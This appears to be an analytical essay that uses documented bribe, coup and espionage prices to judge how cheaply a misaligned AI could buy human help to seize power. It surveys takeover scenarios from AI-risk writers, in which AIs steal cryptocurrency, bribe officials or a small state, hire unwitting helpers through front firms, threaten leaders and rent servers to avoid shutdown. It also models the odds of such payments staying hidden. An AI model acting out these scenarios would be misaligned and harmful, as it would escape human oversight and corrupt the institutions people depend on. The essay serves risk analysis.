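# What Money Buys in Political Influence, Bribery and Covert Regime Change, and What an AI Would Have to Spend

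## What is being priced, and how to read a price

Money reaches politics lawfully and unlawfully, through campaign donations, lobbying, bribes to officials, payments to spies, cash for votes, and the secret funds that states spend on parties, newspapers and coups abroad. Court cases, official inquiries and declassified files record many of the actual sums. Economists use these sums to study corruption and the strength of institutions. The sums also bear on the newer question of how much an AI would have to spend to gain political influence.

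Some researchers fear that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, might try to take power from people. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that until robots are as dexterous and common as people, a rogue AI would need people for anything physical, and human industry for its electricity and hardware. They do not find this very reassuring, because the AI could pay individuals or companies to do tasks for it. They list bribery, along with hacking and manipulating public opinion, among the ways it could gain influence, and suggest it might get the money by breaking into cryptocurrency wallets. Where power is concentrated, winning over the people at the top could be enough. They concede that approaching the wrong person could leak part of the plan. This is exposure risk, the chance that someone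 reports or discovers an approach or a payment.

Bengio and colleagues put no price on any of this, and a good deal depends on the price. Call help from people without which a seizure of power would fail *decisive cooperation*. If decisive cooperation costs a few thousand dollars, an AI's dependence on people is a poor safeguard. If it costs billions, or if the people who matter will not sell, the safeguard is a good one. (An AI might also talk people round without paying them. Payments at least leave receipts.)

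### Four things money can buy

The best records of bribe prices come from Peru. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the country's intelligence service in the 1990s under President Alberto Fujimori, bribed legislators, judges and media owners on a large scale, kept signed contracts and filmed the handovers. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses this material to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was a third term for Fujimori. His purchases fall into four kinds, with prices that differ widely.

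The smallest purchase was a single act. The tabloid El Tío charged by the piece: $500 for a short article, $5,000 for a full-page article, and $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline. The paper delivered once, and both sides could see that it had.

Someone who buys access gets a hearing from a decision-maker, or a view of what decision-makers are planning, with no promise about the result. A rough example comes from Peru, where Montesinos paid five opposition congressmen to stay in their parties and inform for him. He learned about the opposition's dealings, but the president's party gained no seats from the arrangement.

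Other prices are for decisions. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos secured the majority by paying twelve opposition members to change sides, which cost him less than $300,000 a month.

The last kind is institutional capture, which is lasting control over what an institution decides rather than one favour from one member. Montesinos sought it over television news by bribing all five private broadcasters and a cable service, for more than $3 million a month in total. For $500,000 of that, Channel 2 let him review each day's news before it aired. The monthly total would have paid for some 750 to 1,000 tabloid headlines, but it did not buy control, because one small cable outlet, Channel N, remained outside the arrangement. In September 2000 an honest congressman got hold of a tape of Montesinos paying a legislator $15,000 a month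 to switch parties. Channel N showed it repeatedly, the bribed channels then showed it too, and the government fell.

Nobody could have worked out the price of television from the price of a headline. One of the two reasons McMillan and Zoido give for why television cost so much more than the other checks on the government is bargaining power. Montesinos needed only some of the opposition's 69 legislators and three of the five Supreme Court judges, so he could replace anyone who asked too much. But he needed every widely watched channel, because a single one outside his control could damage the government by itself. Each owner could therefore hold out for a share of everything that control of television was worth to him.

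The other reason is how much was at stake. Let V(M, J) be the value to Montesinos of his position, where M is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he does not, and J is the same for the judges. (McMillan and Zoido leave the politicians out for simplicity, since they play the same part as the judges.) They argue for this pattern:

V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, and V(0, 1) = 0.

Controlling both the judges and the media is worth more than controlling the media alone. Controlling the judges alone is worth nothing, because free television would show the whole country what was going on and citizens could act together. A low price for one component may therefore be a poor guide to the price of the whole. A Peruvian judge looks cheap, at mostly $5,000 to $10,000 a month, but was worthless to Montesinos without the television channels.

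### Past sums in today's dollars

A documented historical cost can serve as a *benchmark*, an estimate of what a similar result would cost now. The first correction is for inflation. A sum in *constant dollars* is the past sum multiplied by the ratio of two price indices:

sum today = sum then × (index today ÷ index then)

The most famous figure in this field is the $1,000,000 that the CIA's director approved on 4 April 1953 for bringing down the Iranian prime minister, Mohammad Mossadeq, according to the agency's own secret history, *Overthrow of Premier Mossadeq of Iran*. The US consumer price index was 26.6 that month (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Historical Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)*, 2021) and 337.511 in October 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Consumer Price Index*, 2026). The ratio is 12.7, so the million comes to about $12.7 million in October 2026 dollars.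 The Peruvian sums are more recent, and the same adjustment roughly doubles them, to just under $600,000 a month for the majority in Congress and about $6 million or more for television.

This correction is necessary but rather crude, because the index tracks what American city households pay for things like food, rent and fuel, and wasn't designed to track the price of bribing an Iranian general. Bribes can also be measured against the recipient's own income. In 1995 a Peruvian congressman earned about $4,500 a month plus the same again for expenses, and most of the bribes to politicians ran from $5,000 to $20,000, or between one and four and a half times the monthly salary. For judges, McMillan and Zoido put the ratio at one and a half to four. A multiple of salary is probably easier to compare across countries than a dollar figure, but it leaves out the risk of prison and disgrace, which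 people weigh when they take a bribe. In Peru the man paying the bribes had influence over the courts and most of the press, so the same multiple might buy much less where judges and reporters are free.

### Budget, spending and full cost

The Iranian million was a budget. The ambassador and the CIA's station chief in Tehran could spend any or all of it without asking again, if they both agreed. It is less clear how much they spent. According to the CIA's history, the agency paid at least $60,000 (about $760,000 in today's money) to General Fazlollah Zahedi, the man it backed to replace Mossadeq, in the months before the coup. That is a small part of the budget, but MERIP's *The CIA Looks Back at the 1953 Coup in Iran* (2000) adds that the true figure may be much higher. A full account may never appear. Corrigan's *The Battle for Iran*, a later internal CIA history, notes that most of the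 operation's correspondence was lost when files were destroyed in 1962.

Spending could also have gone well past the budget. On 19 August 1953, with the overthrow nearly complete, the Tehran station and the ambassador urgently asked headquarters to hold $5 million ready for the new government and its payroll. The CIA's *Telegram From the Station in Iran to the Central Intelligence Agency* (1953) contains the request but does not prove that anyone paid. Including the $5 million raises the price of the coup from $1 million or less to $6 million, or from at most $12.7 million to about $75 million in today's dollars. A price quoted for a coup is therefore of little use until the reader knows whether it includes money for the new government.

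Both figures understate the full cost. The United States already had an embassy in Tehran, a CIA station with its own officers, and Iranian agents. The team used these agents to spread fear of a communist takeover and to lead the crowds. The million was extra cash on top of all this. A buyer without an embassy, a station or a network would have to build substitutes or do without, and the budget doesn't show what that would cost.

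Peru shows the same gap. Besides paying cash, the government became the country's biggest advertiser and let media companies work off unpaid taxes by running its announcements. Montesinos also fixed lawsuits, arranged loans, blackmailed people with secretly filmed tapes, and had the staff of an intelligence service at his disposal. The $3 million includes none of this. His own statements do not help much either, because people who pay bribes exaggerate too. He once complained that each channel took $2 million a month, while McMillan and Zoido give figures of $1.5 million for the largest channel and about $500,000 each for two others.

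Threats are also part of the full cost, and one case suggests how much they were worth. Baruch Ivcher was the majority owner of Channel 2 when it began to broadcast investigations of the intelligence service in 1997. By his later account, he had already turned down $19 million for a government veto over the news. The Interior Ministry then stripped him of his Peruvian citizenship, which the law required of a television owner, and a compliant judge handed the channel to minority shareholders. The new owners accepted $500,000 a month, a rate at which $19 million would have lasted 38 months. That deal was available only because the state had removed the man who refused the first offer, and the state faced street protests and a resolution of the US House of Representatives as a result.

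### Average and marginal price

The average price is the total divided by the number of things bought. The *marginal price* is what the next one costs, and it can be far higher. If the $300,000 a month went to the twelve congressmen who changed sides, the average was at most $25,000 each. One congresswoman bargained for three weeks and still got only double that, $50,000, because Montesinos could always turn to somebody else. He also bought two more members than he needed, so no single member could threaten the majority by walking out.

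The average price Montesinos paid for a television channel is close to useless as a guide, because he bought six and the seventh, Channel N, brought him down. He may have thought it harmless because it had only tens of thousands of viewers. Or he may have wanted it but been unable to buy it, because it belonged to El Comercio, an old and financially sound newspaper whose owners highly valued its reputation. In that case, the last channel was not for sale at any price, whether $500,000 or $19 million. An estimate that multiplies an average price by the number of people needed assumes that every one of them can be bought, which is the assumption most in need of checking when each of them is indispensable.

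### The people missing from the record

Most known bribes came to light because somebody got caught. The record is therefore distorted by a *selection effect*, because it consists mostly of cases that were exposed or became famous. A list of convicted bribe-takers shows what they took, but not how often offers succeed. That rate is the number of people who accepted a bribe divided by the number who were offered one, and the list leaves out both those who accepted and were never caught and those who refused.

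Montesinos's archive is a much better source than a list of convictions, since he recorded his payments whether or not a prosecutor ever investigated them, but it has large gaps. Congress holds more than 1,600 of the tapes and has released only a fraction of them. Montesinos claimed from jail that there were over 30,000. McMillan and Zoido put the bribes to judges at $250,000 a month, but their records account for only about $100,000 of that, and the rest is a guess about 26 judges for whom they had no figures.

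A price also doesn't show how often bribe offers succeed. Montesinos bought 17 of the 69 opposition congressmen. If he approached only those 17, everyone he asked accepted. If he approached all 69, about one in four did. The prices would be the same in both cases, but anyone trying to repeat the scheme would have better odds in the first.

Refusals also matter because a person who refuses can report the approach. Suppose, for illustration, that each approach independently has a 5 percent chance of being reported. After 17 approaches, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or about 58 percent, however low the price per person.

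The selection effect can bias known prices in either direction, so we can't correct them by simply marking them all up or down. Large payments leave more traces than small ones, which would make the known prices too high, but careless people may both sell cheaply and get caught more often, which would make them too low. The bias is easier to guess for coups. Cheap successes become famous while cheap failures may never become public, so a collection of famous cases will tend to make money look more effective than it was.

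## The view that decisive help is cheap

Several writers on AI risk think a misaligned AI could get the human help it needed without much trouble or expense. Their arguments differ, and the following is a reconstruction of what they have in common.

1. Small sums have produced large political results. (Empirical)
2. Some people will do almost anything for pay. (Empirical)
3. An AI can make offers to many people at once. (Empirical)
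4. An AI can hide what the work is for, so it can also hire people who would refuse if they knew. (Empirical)
5. Help of this kind is enough for a seizure of power. (Only partly empirical)
6. Therefore, decisive cooperation is cheap.

Some of the empirical premises are better supported than others. Software can make many offers at once, and The Blaze reports that AI agents already post small paid jobs on the website RentAHuman.ai for people to bid on. It is also true that some people will do almost anything for pay, but the premise is vague about which people. It holds for contract killers but may not hold for anyone who commands a regiment. The claim about small sums relies on famous cases, such as the CIA's million-dollar budget for Iran or the budget of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose staff posed as Americans online around the 2016 election. These cases support the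 claim only if the money caused the result. How well an AI could hide the purpose of a job depends on the job. Someone can rent out a warehouse without knowing what it is for, but a general paid to keep his troops in barracks during a coup would almost certainly understand why.

The argument depends mostly on premise 5, which the people who hold this view seldom state. Past prices cannot settle it, because it depends on what an AI takeover would involve, and nobody has seen one.

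### Where the money would come from

The researcher Carl Shulman argued for this view at length in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He starts from AIs that have already subverted the software meant to control them. They have enormous thinking power but few physical possessions, so they will favour methods that take a lot of knowledge and little equipment, such as stealing money online. Shulman's example is North Korea, whose government raises revenue by stealing money around the world, although its hackers are weak beside those of the United States or China. A more capable thief could presumably steal more and use the money to hire people for physical work.

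Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, arrives at a large budget without theft, and without assuming that the AIs are cleverer than people. Suppose that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers that trained it could then run it for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies working for one year. Karnofsky thinks each copy might have the skills of a highly paid engineer or trader. If each earned only $1,000 in that year (a figure for illustration, not his), the total would be $300 billion, more than twenty thousand times the Iranian budget in today's money. Some of this would evaporate in practice. The earnings would belong to whoever ran the copies until the AIs found a way to divert them, and 300 million new workers would push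 down the pay for the work they did.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a longer list of sources of money: theft, investment, the sale of goods and services, and influence over people who are already rich. He says the amount would depend on where the AI started, how able it was, and what competition and constraints it faced. In his example of an easy case for the defenders, a laboratory notices that an AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down.

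All of this concerns how much an AI could spend, not how much help costs. An AI with $300 billion could afford very expensive help. If someone expects AIs to be that rich, their argument does not depend on small sums having produced large results, and it would be only slightly weaker without premise 1.

### What hired people would do

Patel objected that the financial system is full of delays and regulations, and that somebody has to turn up in person to open a bank account. He asked how an AI would set up all these employment contracts. Shulman narrowed his claim in reply. Even tens of billions in stolen dollars, he said, would not build "a nation-scale military". The money would pay for quiet, illicit actions by people whom the AI had contacted electronically, some of them criminals and some with a false idea of what they were doing. This is a much smaller claim than that an AI could buy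 a government, and it leaves the objection about bank accounts largely unanswered.

In Karnofsky's version, the hired people do more ordinary work. AIs that want to avoid being switched off need somewhere to run, so their human allies rent servers and buy property in their own names. Because the property officially belongs to people, the authorities may not easily notice anything wrong. The AIs could pay these allies with profitable ideas instead of cash, promise to treat them well once the AIs are in charge, or threaten them. If the work is this ordinary, it should be cheap, because many people could do it. The AIs could go elsewhere whenever somebody asked too much, as Montesinos could with the opposition congressmen.

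A company can also hide what people are working for. Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, point out that it can divide its work so that employees need not know who or what controls the whole. They imagine an AI that runs a network of such firms and comes to dominate the market within a decade or less. They are writing about an AI that somebody built to do harm, but the point would also apply to one misaligned by accident. It is less clear whether outsiders could be kept ignorant too, since banks and tax offices ask who owns a firm.

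Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe the scenario that requires the fewest human helpers. On the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, they write that an AI could get help by "paying, blackmailing, tricking, or even just asking". They compare it to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison, and suggest that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. As evidence that some help is free, they cite the many users who demanded the return of GPT-4o, a rather flattering chatbot, when OpenAI switched it off, and a language model that caused hundreds of people to show up for a nonexistent Halloween parade.

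Going to a parade takes only an evening, though, and complaining to OpenAI takes less, so neither is much evidence of who would help with something dangerous. The crime bosses are a better comparison, but they built their organisations and reputations for violence before they went to prison, and an AI would have to begin without either. If two assistants really are enough, the price of help hardly matters. Even at $10 million each, they would together cost less than two Iranian budgets in today's money. That argument depends almost entirely on what the AI can invent rather than on what people will do for money.

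### Buying a law, or one small state

Pistono and Yampolskiy make the boldest claim about political institutions, that a hostile AI would seek control of the House and the Senate through lobbying, "at a fraction of the energy and time expenditure (cost)" of other means. They base this on a 2011 book by the law professor Lawrence Lessig, which they cite for the finding that 0.05 percent of Americans can consistently get laws passed against the will of the majority.

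This is weak support for a claim about price. They give no sum and don't say which other means they have in mind. Even if Lessig is right, 0.05 percent of Americans is more than 150,000 people, many of whom presumably have long-standing political interests and connections, and a newcomer might not be able to buy the same influence. Economists also find it odd that so little money goes into politics when government decisions are worth so much (the Tullock puzzle), and one possible answer is that money buys less in politics than people suppose.

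Pistono and Yampolskiy have a better argument about treaties. If all the major nations agreed to ban the development of human-level AI, a group that wanted to build it anyway would need only one country, preferably a very small one, to stay out. The simplest way to arrange that would be to bribe its officials. Pistono and Yampolskiy think it reasonable to assume that somebody would eventually find a willing government. The price should be low, because any small state would do, so none could hold out for more as the owners of Peru's television channels could.

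Unfortunately for the buyer, one report may do as much damage as one acceptance does good. Suppose the group approaches governments one after another, and each has a chance *a* of accepting, a chance *r* of reporting the offer, and otherwise just says no. The chance that somebody accepts before anybody reports is then at most

a ÷ (a + r).

If *a* is 2 percent and *r* is 5 percent (both invented for illustration), this comes to about 29 percent, no matter how many governments the buyer can try. Being able to make many offers therefore helps a buyer who can survive being reported much more than one who cannot.

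### Allies who want something other than money

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) that a small force can win by gaining local allies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. By the final assault on the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, at least 80 for every Spaniard. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage and ruled through puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Europeans, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

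Kokotajlo's explanation is a modest lead in technology and greater skill and experience in strategy and diplomacy. It does not involve payment. Cortés's allies joined him because they resented Aztec rule. Kokotajlo infers that an AI takeover might look less like a war between robots and people than a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers that end up in charge.

He says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. After readers pressed him on the role of disease, he restricted the claim to times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew the restriction after reading three long histories. He also denies having picked his cases to fit. He had never heard of Afonso when he began writing, and looked for a third example because he expected one to exist. That is some evidence against selective choice, but he was looking for another success. He says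 that the conquistadors did not have many failures, but he does not list the failed expeditions, which are needed to calculate a success rate.

Shulman uses the same history and adds an account of what an AI could offer. He told Patel that countries behind in AI might trade a great deal for access to the most advanced systems. An escaped AI could offer a government such as North Korea's the technology to catch up, in return for workers and a place to build robots or data centres. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar bargain, in which a dictator helps a rogue AI in exchange for technological or political advantages. What the AI offers might be hugely valuable to the government, yet the AI would give up very little, because it can hand over a design and keep a copy. Dollar figures from past bribes are a poor guide to such a trade.

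Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to accept. "One might hope that," Shulman answered, but he gave two reasons why a government might. The AI could hand over something whose benefits the government could check at once, and it could point out that another government might agree if this one refused. He also thinks an AI could threaten to kill individual leaders who refused, though that would be coercion rather than payment.

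### Whether money would be enough

Only Pistono and Yampolskiy come close to treating money as sufficient, and then only for particular targets, such as a legislature or the officials of one small state. Shulman treats it as helpful at most. When Patel brought up AI propaganda, Shulman replied that people resist persuasion and that you have to think of "a portfolio of all of these as tools". The portfolio includes cyberattacks, threats and bargains with states as well as payments. He also describes a path on which the AIs don't need to pay anyone, because if they stay quiet, people who believe that AI is under control will build automated factories and armies for them. The AIs would hire people on the other path, where they act early, perhaps because they expect a later generation of AIs to replace them.

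Carlsmith hardly believes that help would be cheap. He lists payment among the ways an AI might obtain human labour, along with promises, persuasion and coercion, but he gives the list partly to show how many constraints an AI would face. He expects the AI to face better defences than today's, some of them run by other AIs, and does not think it is certain to succeed.

The historical prices therefore matter much more to some of these writers' arguments than to others. If legislatures turned out to be expensive to influence, Pistono and Yampolskiy's claim about lobbying would fail, while Shulman could drop bribery and keep most of his argument.

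The price may also change as AIs advance. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models rival AIs that bid for people as partners. Competition raises people's share until winning leaves an AI no better off than losing. But once AIs no longer depend on people, human help is worth nothing to them, however many AIs there are. The promises in Karnofsky's scenario would fall due at about the time the AIs stopped needing anyone, so the AIs might have little reason to keep them. The Spanish broke their treaties with Cortés's allies after the conquest. People who foresee this may insist on payment in advance, and then promises would no longer be a cheap substitute for money.

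## The view that money buys services but not control

Sceptics can accept that an AI could hire a great deal of help, since renting a warehouse or planting a headline takes little besides money. They doubt that many such services together amount to power. Whoever controls an army or a government needs people to keep obeying when obedience is dangerous and someone else is making them offers, and money alone may not reliably secure that obedience.

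### A trillion dollars and a factory permit

The technology reporter Timothy B. Lee argued for this view in an exchange with readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI. In response to Karnofsky's suggestion that AIs could develop enough military equipment to overpower civilisation, Lee imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and virtual labour equal to a million workers, and asked what it would do next.

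Killer robots have to be built in a large factory, which needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world. Local authorities will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the building is for. The factory also needs many skilled workers, who will figure out what they are building. Some of them will report it, and Lee expects the government to shut the factory down before the robot army is big enough to be dangerous. A remote, deserted Pacific island might have no inspectors, but it would also have no port or airport. Construction there could take years, recruitment would be even harder, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops around the world could make many small arms, but Lee thinks a global war would also require heavy equipment that needs larger sites.

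More money doesn't remove these obstacles. A bigger budget means a bigger factory, with more workers who can see what they are making, so the risk of exposure grows with spending.

Lee concedes that a superintelligent AI might think of something he can't. His argument is also rather narrow, since it concerns building an army from nothing. That is about the most conspicuous thing anyone could do with a trillion dollars, and Shulman had told Patel that stolen billions would not build a nation-scale military. The obstacles Lee describes hardly apply to Karnofsky's rented servers or to the two laboratory assistants whom Yudkowsky and Soares imagine.

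One of Lee's readers argued that an AI that took over the software in an Amazon warehouse could send goods anywhere without the workers knowing, because they pack according to the software's instructions. Such an AI, the reader wrote, "doesn't need an army of loyal human co-conspirators". Someone who appears to be Lee replied that he had trouble seeing how anyone gets from traffic jams and swarms of consumer drones to taking over the world. He could accept that an AI would get all these services and still doubt that they would give it control.

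### Why a bribe is a weak hold

No court will enforce a bribe. If the recipient does less than he promised, the payer cannot sue, and the recipient cannot sue if the money stops. Two things keep such a bargain going, the prospect of further payments and the fear of punishment. Leaving out conscience, a recipient stays loyal roughly as long as

w × T + P > R,

where *w* is the monthly payment, *T* is the number of months for which he expects it to continue, *P* is what the payer's punishment would cost him, and *R* is what he would gain by changing sides.

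A legislator who is paid $15,000 a month and expects 20 more months of payments stands to receive another $300,000. A rival who offers $350,000 will win him over unless the legislator fears a punishment worth more than $50,000 to him. A payer who cannot punish anyone has to match every such offer to keep his support.

*T* can also collapse when recipients suspect that the payer is about to fall, because they stop expecting further payments. A large monthly sum then secures their loyalty no better than a small one, just when the payer needs them most. Peru's bribed television channels fit this pattern. After Channel N showed the tape that brought Montesinos down, they broadcast it too. Soldiers may behave similarly. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson tells the podcaster Daniel Filan that, according to the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, soldiers mostly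 side with whoever they expect to win.

Montesinos had plenty of *P*, which he used against Ivcher, and his influence over the courts let him protect the people he paid. An AI that has just escaped from a laboratory has no such power. It could threaten to expose a recipient, but exposure would also help investigators trace the AI. If it cannot protect recipients from prosecution, they will presumably want more money for the risk.

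Payment in advance, which wary recipients may insist on, makes the problem worse, because *w × T* is then zero from the day the money arrives and the recipient has no financial reason to deliver. Instalments solve this only if the recipient trusts the payer to keep paying.

Lee's side also thinks an AI would be at a disadvantage in winning trust. In the discussion of a second Understanding AI essay, someone who appears to be Lee replied that people are most easily persuaded by those they know, and more easily face to face than by telephone or text, whereas an AI "starts off with no friends". This argument looks weaker than it once did, as Davidson told Filan that some recent studies of AI persuasion had surprised him. Still, changing someone's opinion in a conversation is much easier than getting them to commit a crime for a stranger.

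An AI would have one real advantage over a human payer: it could check on many people with little effort. People who take money and do the minimum get away with it when nobody checks. Montesinos reviewed Channel 2's news every day before it aired, and software could do that for a thousand channels. It would have more trouble checking on a general who has promised to keep his troops in barracks, because that promise is tested only once.

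### Many members, and any of them can talk

The difficulty grows with the number of people a payer needs. For a buyer who makes one offer after another, the chance of an acceptance before the first report is, as before, at most *a* ÷ (*a* + *r*), where *a* is each person's chance of accepting and *r* of reporting. If the buyer needs *k* acceptances, it is at most

(*a* ÷ (*a* + *r*))ᵏ.

Suppose half the people accept and only 5 percent report the offer (these figures are also invented). A buyer who needs one person succeeds about 91 percent of the time. If he needs twelve, the number of congressmen Montesinos paid to change sides, his chance falls to about 32 percent. If he needs fifty, it is below 1 percent.

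People who accept payment can also inform later. If each of twelve recipients has a 0.5 percent chance of informing in any month, the chance that at least one informs within a year is 1 − 0.995¹⁴⁴, or about 51 percent. The payer has to survive both dangers, and the second lasts as long as the arrangement does.

Both calculations treat people as independent, but colleagues talk to each other. In the same Understanding AI discussion, someone who is apparently Lee predicted that if a stranger asked several people at one company oddly specific questions, the company would notice the pattern and tell its staff not to talk to him. Each approach would then make the next one riskier. Another reader asked whether large organisations had really proved so good at spotting phishing, the fake messages that trick staff into giving up passwords. That is a fair objection to Lee's faith in organisations.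 But someone who falls for a fake message has performed one service by mistake, and it is harder to see how such mistakes would keep a committee voting the way a buyer wants for years.

Recipients also have a strong reason to keep quiet, since they can't inform without confessing. Montesinos had dozens of people on his payroll, and the decisive leak was one of his own tapes. Sceptics can reply that he ran the intelligence service and had influence over the courts, so there was hardly anyone safe to confess to. Someone who discovered that a rogue AI was paying him might expect gratitude from the authorities, and perhaps immunity, which would make *R* large.

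Richard Hanania, who has an academic background in political science, raises a more general doubt in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, arguing that intelligence has diminishing returns. (The title pits an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips against the Chinese Communist Party.) Applied to bribery, this would mean that a cleverer payer chooses recipients better, but only up to a point, because much of what recipients will do depends on events and on each other. Hanania calls his confidence "pretty low" and himself a complete novice on AI, so his essay adds an idea to the sceptics' case but not much authority.

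### Human support as a check on coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of why control depends on people, though its purpose is very different. They point out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. People's reluctance to follow illegal orders has been a crucial check on rulers. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Like Lee, they think that raising a private army takes so many people for so long that secrecy is "virtually impossible".

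Seizing power may not be enough either. Davidson told Filan about a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because so many parts of society came to oppose it. He also called it "a really, really tall ask" for an American president to get the armed forces' active help with a coup, because they are so loyal to the Constitution.

This supports the sceptics only partly, because Forethought argues that a coup needs willing people but does not examine whether money can make them willing. The need for willing people has also often failed as a check on coups. Between 1950 and 2010, more than 200 coups succeeded, some with only a few battalions because the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. An AI that needs to control only one badly governed country faces a much weaker check than one that needs to control the United States.

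Forethought mainly argues that advanced AI could remove the check altogether. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a head of state or the head of an AI company could seize power without human supporters. The systems might be openly loyal to that person, or somebody might have trained them to be secretly loyal. The researchers mostly worry about people using AI to seize power, but they add that a misaligned AI might help with such a coup and later take power for itself.

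The sceptics' objections mostly don't apply to replacing people rather than paying them. A rival can't bribe a robot soldier whose loyalty is fixed. A developer who has built that loyalty into one system can copy it into thousands, whereas a briber has to win over each officer separately. Robot labour could also be cheap. Forethought cites a rough estimate by Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 once factories make them in large numbers. That estimate doesn't include the extra pay a person might demand for risking prison or acting against their conscience. It also assumes that robots can do the work, and the researchers say that matching people at every task would take significant technical progress.

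Their proposed defences would recreate among AI systems the divisions that now exist among people. Armies would buy AI systems from several independent developers, the systems would refuse illegal orders, and no single person could command enough of them to stage a coup. Lee seems to want something similar. In a reply that appears to be his, he agrees that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned on them, and he proposes keeping it away from weapons and other key infrastructure.

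If Forethought is right, the sceptics' case applies only while people still hold the posts that a seizure of power depends on. After that, the price of human cooperation would no longer matter, and past bribes would no longer be useful evidence.

### Where the two views part

Both sides can agree that money buys errands and that Montesinos bought a good part of a state. They disagree on four questions that evidence could help settle.

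1. **Do paid people deliver?** The test is to compare what recipients promised with what they did, especially after a better offer or once the payer seemed to be losing. If only half of them deliver, the real price of each result is at least twice the price of a recipient.

2. **Do many purchases add up to control of an institution?** One favourable vote after one payment proves little. Better evidence of institutional capture would be a long run of decisions that would otherwise have gone the other way. The success rate of covert regime change bears on this too.

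3. **Does the price stay low when the stakes are high and the payer is unknown?** Here the useful comparisons are between prices for similar acts at low and high stakes, and between what strangers pay and what governments or familiar patrons pay. Peru helps with the first comparison but not the second, because everyone knew who Montesinos was.

4. **Can payments to many people stay hidden?** The record should show how many people took money, how long the secret lasted and who gave it away. The selection effect is at its worst here, and the best remedy is archives that governments open decades later, because they can reveal payments that nobody noticed at the time.

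## What spies were paid, and whether money recruited them

Spy cases are good evidence on whether people who take money deliver what they promised. The seller is usually an *insider*, a person with authorised access to an institution's secrets, systems or decisions. When investigators catch one, they try to establish both what he was paid and what he handed over, and much of this becomes public in indictments, plea agreements and damage reports.

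Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994, may have received about $2.5 million, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994). Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow in three periods, and the cash payments to him listed in the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) add up to at least $571,000. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, lists John Walker, a navy radioman, as one of only four Americans who made $1 million or more. Ronald Pelton, a former National Security Agency analyst, got about $35,000, and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency took nothing beyond some expenses.

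| Spy | Years of spying | Received | In October 2026 dollars | What the buyer got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 1985–94 | about $2.5 million | about $7 million | Virtually all the Soviet agents of the CIA that he knew of |
| Hanssen | 1979–81, 1985–91, 1999–2001 | at least $571,000, plus three diamonds | at least $1.6 million, plus the diamonds | Dozens of human sources, US plans for nuclear war |
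| Walker | late 1960s to 1985 | $1 million or more | roughly $6 million or more | Keys to the US Navy's coded messages |
| Pelton | 1980–85 | about $35,000 | about $125,000 | A US tap on a Soviet undersea cable |
| Montes | 1985–2001 | expenses only | expenses only | US intelligence on Cuba |

The conversions use the price index for the middle of each payment period, because the dates of most individual payments are not public. The conversion for Walker is the roughest. A million dollars would be worth about $3 million today if he had received it all in 1985, and nearly $10 million if he had received it all in 1968.

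What spies were paid had little to do with the value of their secrets. Pelton, who had gone bankrupt, betrayed one of the most closely guarded American operations of the period for about 6 percent of what Hanssen received. Montes spied for Cuba for 16 years without pay because she disagreed with US policy towards Latin America. Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn, who are among Herbig's cases, also spied for Cuba out of conviction and without pay, for three decades.

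### What the KGB got for its money

The Ames case shows that it can be hard to say what a payment was for. When Ames separated from his first wife, he agreed to pay her $12,600 over time and to take on $33,350 of debts, a total of $45,950. He worked in CIA counterintelligence and had access to the agency's operations involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide. In April 1985 he left a note at the Soviet embassy in Washington asking the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, for $50,000 (about $157,000 today). He seems to have based the price on what he owed rather than on the information he could provide.

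The KGB paid Ames in May for the names of two or three Soviets who had offered their services to the CIA. He believed the KGB already controlled these people, so he considered the information "essentially valueless". He told investigators he had meant to stop there.

On 13 June Ames handed over documents identifying more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. The KGB had not asked for them or promised him any more money. Ames could never fully explain why he did it. He said he felt he had crossed a line and could not step back, and that he was sure there was "as much money as I could ever use". He also wanted to get rid of the sources best placed to tell the CIA about him. The KGB promised him $2 million only later that year, on top of regular cash payments of $20,000 to $50,000. He said this promise "sealed his cooperation".

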